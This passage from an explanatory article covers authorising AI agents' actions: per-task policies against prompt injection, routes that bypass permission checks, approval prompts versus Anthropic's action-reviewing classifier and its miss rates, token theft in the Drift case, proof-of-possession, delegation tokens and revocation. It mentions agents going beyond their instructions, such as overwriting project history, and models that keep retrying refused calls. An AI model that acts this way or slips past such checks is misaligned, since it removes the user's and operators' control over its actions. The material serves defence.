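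Sapien avoids this by creating a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes the rules. It doesn't read emails or web pages at this stage, so a prompt injection in the customer's email can't affect them. For the manager's request, the policy might require the assistant to:

1. Read the email that the customer sent on Tuesday.
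2. Find that customer's record.
3. Change its phone number once, to a number that appears in the email.

The assistant gets the new number only when it reads the email, so the software has to store what earlier calls returned. A simple list of permitted tools couldn't express this rule.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, and agents' success rates stayed within a few percentage points of their rates without it. To test security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy would permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, and 62–85% in Toolathlon. A list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks in Toolathlon.

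A vague request still produces a loose policy. If the manager writes "tidy up the customer list", the generated rules may permit many changes. Sapien can't protect her if she names the wrong customer. If Tuesday's email contains two phone numbers, the rules above would allow either.

The agent provider can run this kind of check better because it has the manager's request, while the database company receives only the resulting calls. The database company should still enforce its own policy, since it can't see whether the provider runs a check or whether that check works.

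### Covering every route

A gate protects the customer records only if every route to them passes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder named this requirement complete mediation in 1975. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their definition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Tiffany and colleagues assume that every tool call passes through Sapien, and Uchibeke assumes that the agent's software always runs the hook.

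Suppose the agent provider checks calls to `update_record` but also lets the assistant run programs. A program could bypass the check by sending an update directly to the database company. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks in an agent's framework may miss some of these routes, and describes systems that enforce limits elsewhere. For example, ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound restricts what MCP server processes can do.

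The database company can cover more routes by putting the check on its own servers, which every update must eventually reach. As with an orientation lock, the policy must also cover bulk imports, older API versions and any other way to change a record.

Users can also create gaps in these checks for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In its newer auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest rules, so the commands they covered go through a check again.

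Even when every call is checked, something may change between the check and the moment the tool runs. If the assistant asks to update "the first search result", that result could be a different customer by the time the update runs. The database company should require a fixed record number and confirm that the old phone number hasn't changed at the moment it saves the new one.

### Cryptographic evidence that a request complied

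A log can show that a request passed a check, but only to someone who trusts whoever keeps the log. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a proof of concept that relies less on this trust by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

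Suppose the manager's employer lets only senior sales staff change customer records and wants to keep its staff grades private. In the proof of concept, an agent proves three things together:

- It knows the secret linked to its public identifier.
- Its plan matches a published hash.
- Its plan and private details satisfy the policy.

The manager's grade would be one of the private details. A gateway verifies the proof and checks that nobody has used it before. The published conditions don't include an employer's signature on the private details, so a working system would have to add one to stop an agent from inventing a grade.

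Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández measured the costs in 20 runs on a desktop computer:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Prepare the private inputs | 62 ms |
| Create the proof | 352 ms |
| Verify the proof | 309 ms |

These add up to about 0.7 seconds per request, and each proof was 805 bytes. The times include starting the software from the command line, so a service that runs continuously would probably be faster. But the test used a small, fixed policy, and a more complicated one would take longer to prove.

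Users must also trust the one-time process that generated the system's keys, and changing the policy means rebuilding the software that creates the proofs. No independent specialist has audited the cryptographic design.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the agent's software carried out the request it describes. The assistant could prove that changing one phone number is allowed and then send a different update. The service has to compare the actual update with the one in the proof, or get trustworthy evidence of what ran.

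For the policy in the example, the database company would gain little from a proof, because it can already see the proposed change and check it directly. A proof would be more useful when the decision depends on information that the company shouldn't see.

### Asking a person

Some decisions are hard to put into rules. The manager may know that a customer has moved to a new email domain, but the database company's software has no record of the move, so it is reasonable to hold that change for her approval.

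The Open Agent Passport specification includes this option, but its reference software did not support it in March. The published algorithm also appears to have one approval setting for each passport. If an operator switched it on, the software would hold every call that the other rules allowed, including harmless ones.

If a gate holds too many calls for approval, people start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks in which a criminal keeps sending someone sign-in notifications until they approve one. NIST also warns that an agent could use a request for human input to ask for a password, so an approval page should never accept passwords.

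Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands may be safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's proposed actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

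Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for these prompts, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the gap is very large. People caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. A reviewer who saw only a few unusual requests might do better.

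The classifier also checks each action, but it uses a model's judgement instead of fixed rules. In the version Anthropic described earlier, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This makes it harder for the agent or a malicious web page to manipulate it.

In Anthropic's tests, that version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The tests of the Open Agent Passport lack a figure like this. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

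In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A fixed rule against overwriting history would prevent this mistake, but only if someone had already written it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. But after three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user to take over. A limit like this would also suit the database company. Under the strictest policy in Uchibeke's replay, models made 9,385 transfer calls that were refused in 4,960 runs, so they often tried again after a refusal.

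### Approving a plan in advance

An agent can also make fewer requests by asking for approval of a whole plan. NIST mentions pre-approved "flight plans" as one approach. The manager could approve a plan to read Tuesday's email, find customer 4821 and replace the phone number, without approving each step.

People may consider plans more carefully than individual commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts. But users might reject a safe plan because it solves the problem the wrong way, so the difference doesn't show that people are better at noticing danger in plans.

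The manager's approval limits the assistant only if software compares each later call with the plan. If the plan is to change one phone number and the assistant proposes changing an email address, the software should stop the call and ask the manager again. Sapien's method could turn the approved plan into rules for this comparison.

A plan shouldn't be so detailed that every small surprise requires a new approval. For example, it could allow any number of searches, in case the first finds nothing, while limiting the assistant to one update. If the assistant finds two customers with the same name, though, it should ask the manager which one she means.

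Some users prefer to supervise the agent as it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. This kind of supervision can work for a long programming task, but an agent can change a phone number in less than a second. The manager would probably notice a mistake too late to prevent it, and would need the old number to correct it.

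## Keeping credentials tied to the agent that was checked

A per-action check can confirm that a new phone number fits the policy, but it relies on the credential to show that the request comes from the manager's assistant. The database company may have issued that credential weeks earlier. Since then, a stranger could have copied it, or the agent provider could have switched the assistant to a different model.

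A credential can become separated from the agent that earned it in four ways:

- **Theft:** a stranger copies the assistant's token and uses it from another computer.
- **Sharing:** the manager pastes the token into a second agent, or gives an agent her own password.
- **Delegation:** the assistant starts a subagent to make the edit and hands over its token.
- **Alteration:** the assistant keeps its token, but somebody changes its model, prompt or tools.

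With an ordinary bearer token, the database company can't distinguish these cases, because it sees a valid token each time. But they need different remedies, because an altered assistant still rightfully holds its token and will pass a check designed to catch thieves.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat product for company websites, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce records through OAuth. Google's threat-intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud services. Google later said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

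The customers had approved the real Drift, so a clearer consent page would not have helped them, though it might have helped in the Data Loader campaign. Salesforce did not check that the program presenting Drift's token was Drift.

Salesloft later said that the attackers had got into its GitHub account months earlier, then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens there. This one break-in at a supplier gave them access to accounts at hundreds of its customers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. By then the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

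### Short lifetimes

If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any point in its life, a stolen one-year API key will work for another six months on average, and a stolen one-hour token for another 30 minutes.

A thief who copied one record a second would need about 11 hours to copy all 40,000 of the employer's customer records. A one-hour token would limit him to 3,600, or 9% of them. With the one-year key, he could copy them all the same day and come back every week for new customers' records. But if the token allows bulk export, he might need only a few minutes, so the one-hour limit would offer little protection.

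Many agents run for much less than an hour. NIST notes that organisations often deploy short-lived agents without giving them equally short-lived credentials. If the assistant finishes the errand in two minutes, a thief could still use a one-hour token for the remaining 58. The assistant could give up the token when it finishes, or the authorisation server could issue shorter-lived ones.

A short-lived access token gives little protection if an attacker also steals the refresh token, because the attacker can exchange it for new access tokens. The attackers used Drift's tokens for at least ten days, so either the access tokens were long-lived or the attackers could renew them.

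An authorisation server can reduce this risk by replacing the refresh token at every use. If the thief uses a copy first, the assistant will later present the old one, which shows that two parties hold it. The server can then cancel both copies and ask the manager to sign in again. This works only if both parties use the token. If the assistant has finished its work and never returns, the thief can keep renewing access without triggering this check.

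On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. These appear to be the token management document that NIST's August post described as a draft.

### Proof that the caller holds a key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, makes a copied token useless without a second secret. For the manager's assistant, it works like this:

1. The assistant generates a pair of linked keys and keeps one private.
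2. When it collects its access token, it sends the public key and signs a short statement with the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each request, the assistant signs a new statement. The statement contains the request's web address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The database company checks the signature and compares the statement with the request. It also checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

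A thief with only the token can't sign the statement. If he also copies a signed statement, it works only for the same type of request to the same address, and the company can reject it if it is more than a few minutes old or its identifier has appeared before.

DPoP doesn't sign the contents of a request. If the assistant sends its update through a dishonest connector that can read the traffic, the connector could replace 555-0187 with another number, and the statement would still match. HTTP Message Signatures, the signing standard that Web Bot Auth also uses, lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. If the signature covers a hash of the contents, a changed phone number would make the check fail. A draft by Justin Richer would use these signatures to tie OAuth tokens to keys, but it would protect the phone number only if the database company required a signature over the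 contents.

NIST says DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. Whether it would have stopped the Drift attackers depends on where Drift kept its private keys. If the keys had been stored beside the tokens, the attackers could have taken both. Keeping the keys in separate hardware that signs requests without releasing the keys would have been safer, though an attacker who controlled Drift's servers might still have been able to use the hardware to sign requests. DPoP also works only if the service receiving the token requires the signed proof, because otherwise a thief can use the token without it.

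### Shared logins and local agents

Proof of possession also makes tokens harder to share, because the manager would have to copy the private key too. If copying the key is inconvenient, she may give the second agent her password instead. NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST says this work is in its early phases.

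Many people run agents on their own computers under their ordinary user accounts, so the agent shares the user's identity even though nobody handed over a password. The agent can open any file the user can open, and the computer's records may not show which of them did it. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. In a sandbox with access to only one database connection, the assistant couldn't pick up an unrelated key from the manager's documents folder.

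### Credentials for a verified program

An agent that proves its identity with a secret has to store that secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids this for programs on an organisation's own servers. Trusted software on the same machine examines each program before the program receives a short-lived credential.

With SPIRE, a widely used implementation, the agent provider would first register a rule describing the assistant's program. When the program asks for a credential, SPIRE gets details about the program from the operating system, such as the account it runs under, and compares them with the rule. If they match, SPIRE gives the program a credential with a name such as `spiffe://assistant.example/sales-assistant`. SPIRE issues a new credential before the old one expires.

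If the rule accepts any program running under a certain account, an attacker who replaces the assistant's program will get a credential too. Requiring a particular hash of the program file prevents this, but it also denies credentials to legitimate updates until somebody registers the new hash, so the provider has to make registration part of its release process.

SPIFFE helps the agent provider more directly than the database company, which can't examine programs on the provider's servers. The two companies can agree to accept each other's SPIFFE credentials, but the database company would then rely on the provider to set sound rules and apply them carefully. SPIFFE also works less well on laptops than on servers, since a user with full control of her machine can interfere with the software that examines programs. NIST says the infrastructure an agent runs on greatly affects how others can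 identify the agent.

### Passing work to a subagent

Suppose the manager's assistant gives the edit to a subagent run by another company. If the assistant hands over its own token, the database company's log will show the assistant making the change, and the subagent will have every permission the assistant had.

OAuth's token exchange standard provides an alternative. The assistant or the subagent presents the existing token to the authorisation server, with evidence of who will do the work, and asks for a new one. The contents of the new token might include:

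```json
{
  "sub": "manager-7f31",
  "aud": "https://api.database.example",
  "scope": "records:write",
  "exp": 1780000300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://editor.example/agent",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the manager, whose authority the agents are using. The first `act` entry identifies the subagent now acting, and the entry inside it identifies the assistant that gave it the job. The server can also drop permissions at this step, so the subagent's token need not allow exports even if the assistant's token did.

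Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider the user and the current agent, but must treat earlier agents in the chain as information only. The database company could use the chain to investigate a mistake, but it would break the standard if it refused a subagent merely because a particular assistant had sent it. The authorisation server would have to apply any such rule when it issues the token.

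Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, covers requests after they enter a company's systems, where one update may pass through several internal programs before it reaches the customer's record. A token service creates a short-lived signed token that describes the user, the purpose and the details of this one transaction, and each program passes it along. If the next program checks the request against the token, a program that was asked to change customer 4821 cannot use the same token to change customer 5000.

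The draft is meant for programs inside one trust domain, such as a single company's systems. If the manager's errand passes from the agent provider to a second company and then to the database company, each step between companies needs another mechanism, such as token exchange or an ID-JAG.

A delegation chain records who passed on authority but not whether they passed on the right instructions. If the assistant tells the subagent to change the wrong customer's number, that customer's record will be wrong even though the token accurately shows who delegated the task.

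### Agents that change after approval

An agent provider may change an assistant's model or prompt many times a year without changing its name, web address or keys. The new version could be better at following instructions or more easily misled by a customer's email. The methods above mostly can't tell the database company that anything has changed:

| Method | Changed program | Changed prompt | Changed model |
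|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| DPoP and signed requests | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| SPIFFE | Detected at the next renewal if the rule includes the program's hash | Detected only if the prompt is among the hashed files | Detected only if the model is among the hashed files |
| Token exchange and transaction tokens | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

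Prompts often come from a database or change with each user, and many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. The agent's program file can therefore stay identical while the agent behaves quite differently.

The provider could compute a fingerprint of the fixed part of the prompt, the list of tools and the model version, and put it in a signed statement with the assistant's credential. The database company would compare the fingerprint with the one it had approved. This would reveal changes by an honest provider, but a dishonest one could keep sending the old fingerprint.

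The fingerprint also can't show whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would change the fingerprint as much as deleting a rule against exports. If the provider released a new version every week, reviewing each one would mean 52 reviews a year for this assistant alone. It would make more sense to let new versions read and edit single records immediately, but require a review before they can make bulk changes.

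#### Binding Agent ID

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that an ordinary signing key proves only that somebody holds it, so a thief could use it to sign the output of a different program. Their system makes the program itself part of the agent's identity.

The agent's identifier combines a cryptographic commitment to its program, which works much like a hash, with a hash of its configuration and the identifier of its owner. The owner registers it on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. Before working with another party, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof covering three things:

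- The operator's face matches a template stored in the agent's configuration.
- The configuration matches the registered hash.
- The registered program carried out each turn of the task, in order.

Each new proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can remove or rearrange a turn without breaking the chain. The owner signs a separate credential specifying what the agent may do.

The researchers measured a prototype on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

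| Stage | Time to create the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 s | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB |
| Task, turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB |
| Task, turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB |
| Task, turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB |

Verifying the longest chain took 93 milliseconds, which would be no burden for the database company. Creating the proofs took about 2 minutes 42 seconds in total. If each later turn took about as long as the earlier ones, a task with 20 turns would need nearly 14 minutes. Lin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable where security matters most and leave faster proofs to future work.

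Registration also costs money. Ethereum, the blockchain they used as a model, measures computation in units called gas. Registering a user took 390,325 units, registering an agent 507,763 and updating an agent 128,837. Prices vary widely, but at a billionth of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, registering an agent would cost about $1.52 and updating it about $0.39. A provider with 10,000 separately registered agents would pay almost $3,900 for each new version.

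Binding Agent ID would detect a changed program, and a changed prompt if the prompt is in the registered configuration. A changed model is harder to detect because the agent calls the model over the internet. The proof can show that a reply came from a particular company's server, such as OpenAI's, but not which model produced it. The company could replace the model and keep the same address, and the agent's identity would still match.

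The face check may also be weaker than it sounds. The published condition requires two lists of numbers, one from the camera and one from the stored template, to be similar enough. This doesn't by itself show that the first list came from a live camera, so someone who copied the configuration might be able to submit the stored template as both lists, unless another check prevents it.

The proof also would not reveal a prompt injection, because the registered program would still have processed a real email and a real model reply.

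### Revoking a credential

When a check fails to prevent misuse, somebody has to revoke the credential. The manager can usually disconnect the assistant on her account page, and her employer's administrator may be able to disconnect it for the whole sales team. The assistant can return its token when it finishes. The database company can act on suspicious requests, and the agent provider may be the first to discover a break-in on its servers.

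The decision then has to reach the server that accepts the token. Many access tokens contain their own signed details, so a server can verify them without contacting another system. This is fast, but the server may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked. If an administrator revokes a one-hour token ten minutes after it was issued, a thief could still use it for the remaining 50 minutes.

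The server can instead check the token with the authorisation server at each request. Revocation then takes effect immediately, but each request takes slightly longer and the authorisation server must stay online. Caching each result for a minute reduces the load but gives a thief up to an extra minute to use a revoked token. If a different company discovers the problem, it can use the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, to send a signed message that a session or credential is no longer valid.

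Revoking the assistant's token may not stop a subagent that has already exchanged it for another, because the token exchange standard lets each system decide whether revoking a token also revokes those derived from it. The database company should therefore record which tokens came from which, or make subagents' tokens expire very quickly.

Microsoft says its identity product for organisations, Entra, keeps issuing tokens to an agent flagged as high-risk or compromised unless the customer has set a policy that blocks the agent. Entra can rate an agent as high-risk if the agent reaches unfamiliar resources, signs in unusually often or repeatedly fails to get access. An administrator can also mark an agent as compromised.

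Customers who set a policy can still leave a gap. Some agents in Entra have both an agent identity and a separate user account, which they use for systems that accept only user accounts. A policy aimed at one doesn't cover the other, and Entra allows token requests from whichever one has no policy.

Disabling an agent stops it from getting new tokens but leaves its permissions in the directory. If someone re-enables the agent, by mistake or in an attack, those permissions return without a new approval. Microsoft recommends removing disabled agents. It also requires each agent to have a sponsor, who decides whether the organisation still needs the agent, and recommends a technical owner to investigate incidents. A compromised agent without an owner may keep its access until somebody notices the problem in a manual review.

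Revoking one credential may not contain an agent that holds several. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop in May where more than 400 participants discussed the difficulty of stopping compromised agents. Because an agent can reach many tools and services, disconnecting one computer may not be enough. The workshop report lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas needing more attention. If the manager's assistant were compromised, her employer would need a list of every service it could reach, including the customer database.

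### NIST's ten tenets

NIST published its ten tenets for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in a post by Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and call for a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent can't change.

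NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets according to the risk. For example, preventing a confused deputy attack requires clear delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same inputs.

Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. The database company could already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, but tracing a change through several companies' agents to the person who started the job is harder, partly because some of the relevant specifications are still drafts. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise described the identity systems that agents depend on as still maturing, and warned that what people expect of these systems doesn't match what organisations have put in place.

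Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST's cybersecurity centre begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update. He also said that people in the field disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and that more of them favour adapting. The centre plans to test commercially available products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs and instructions for building them.
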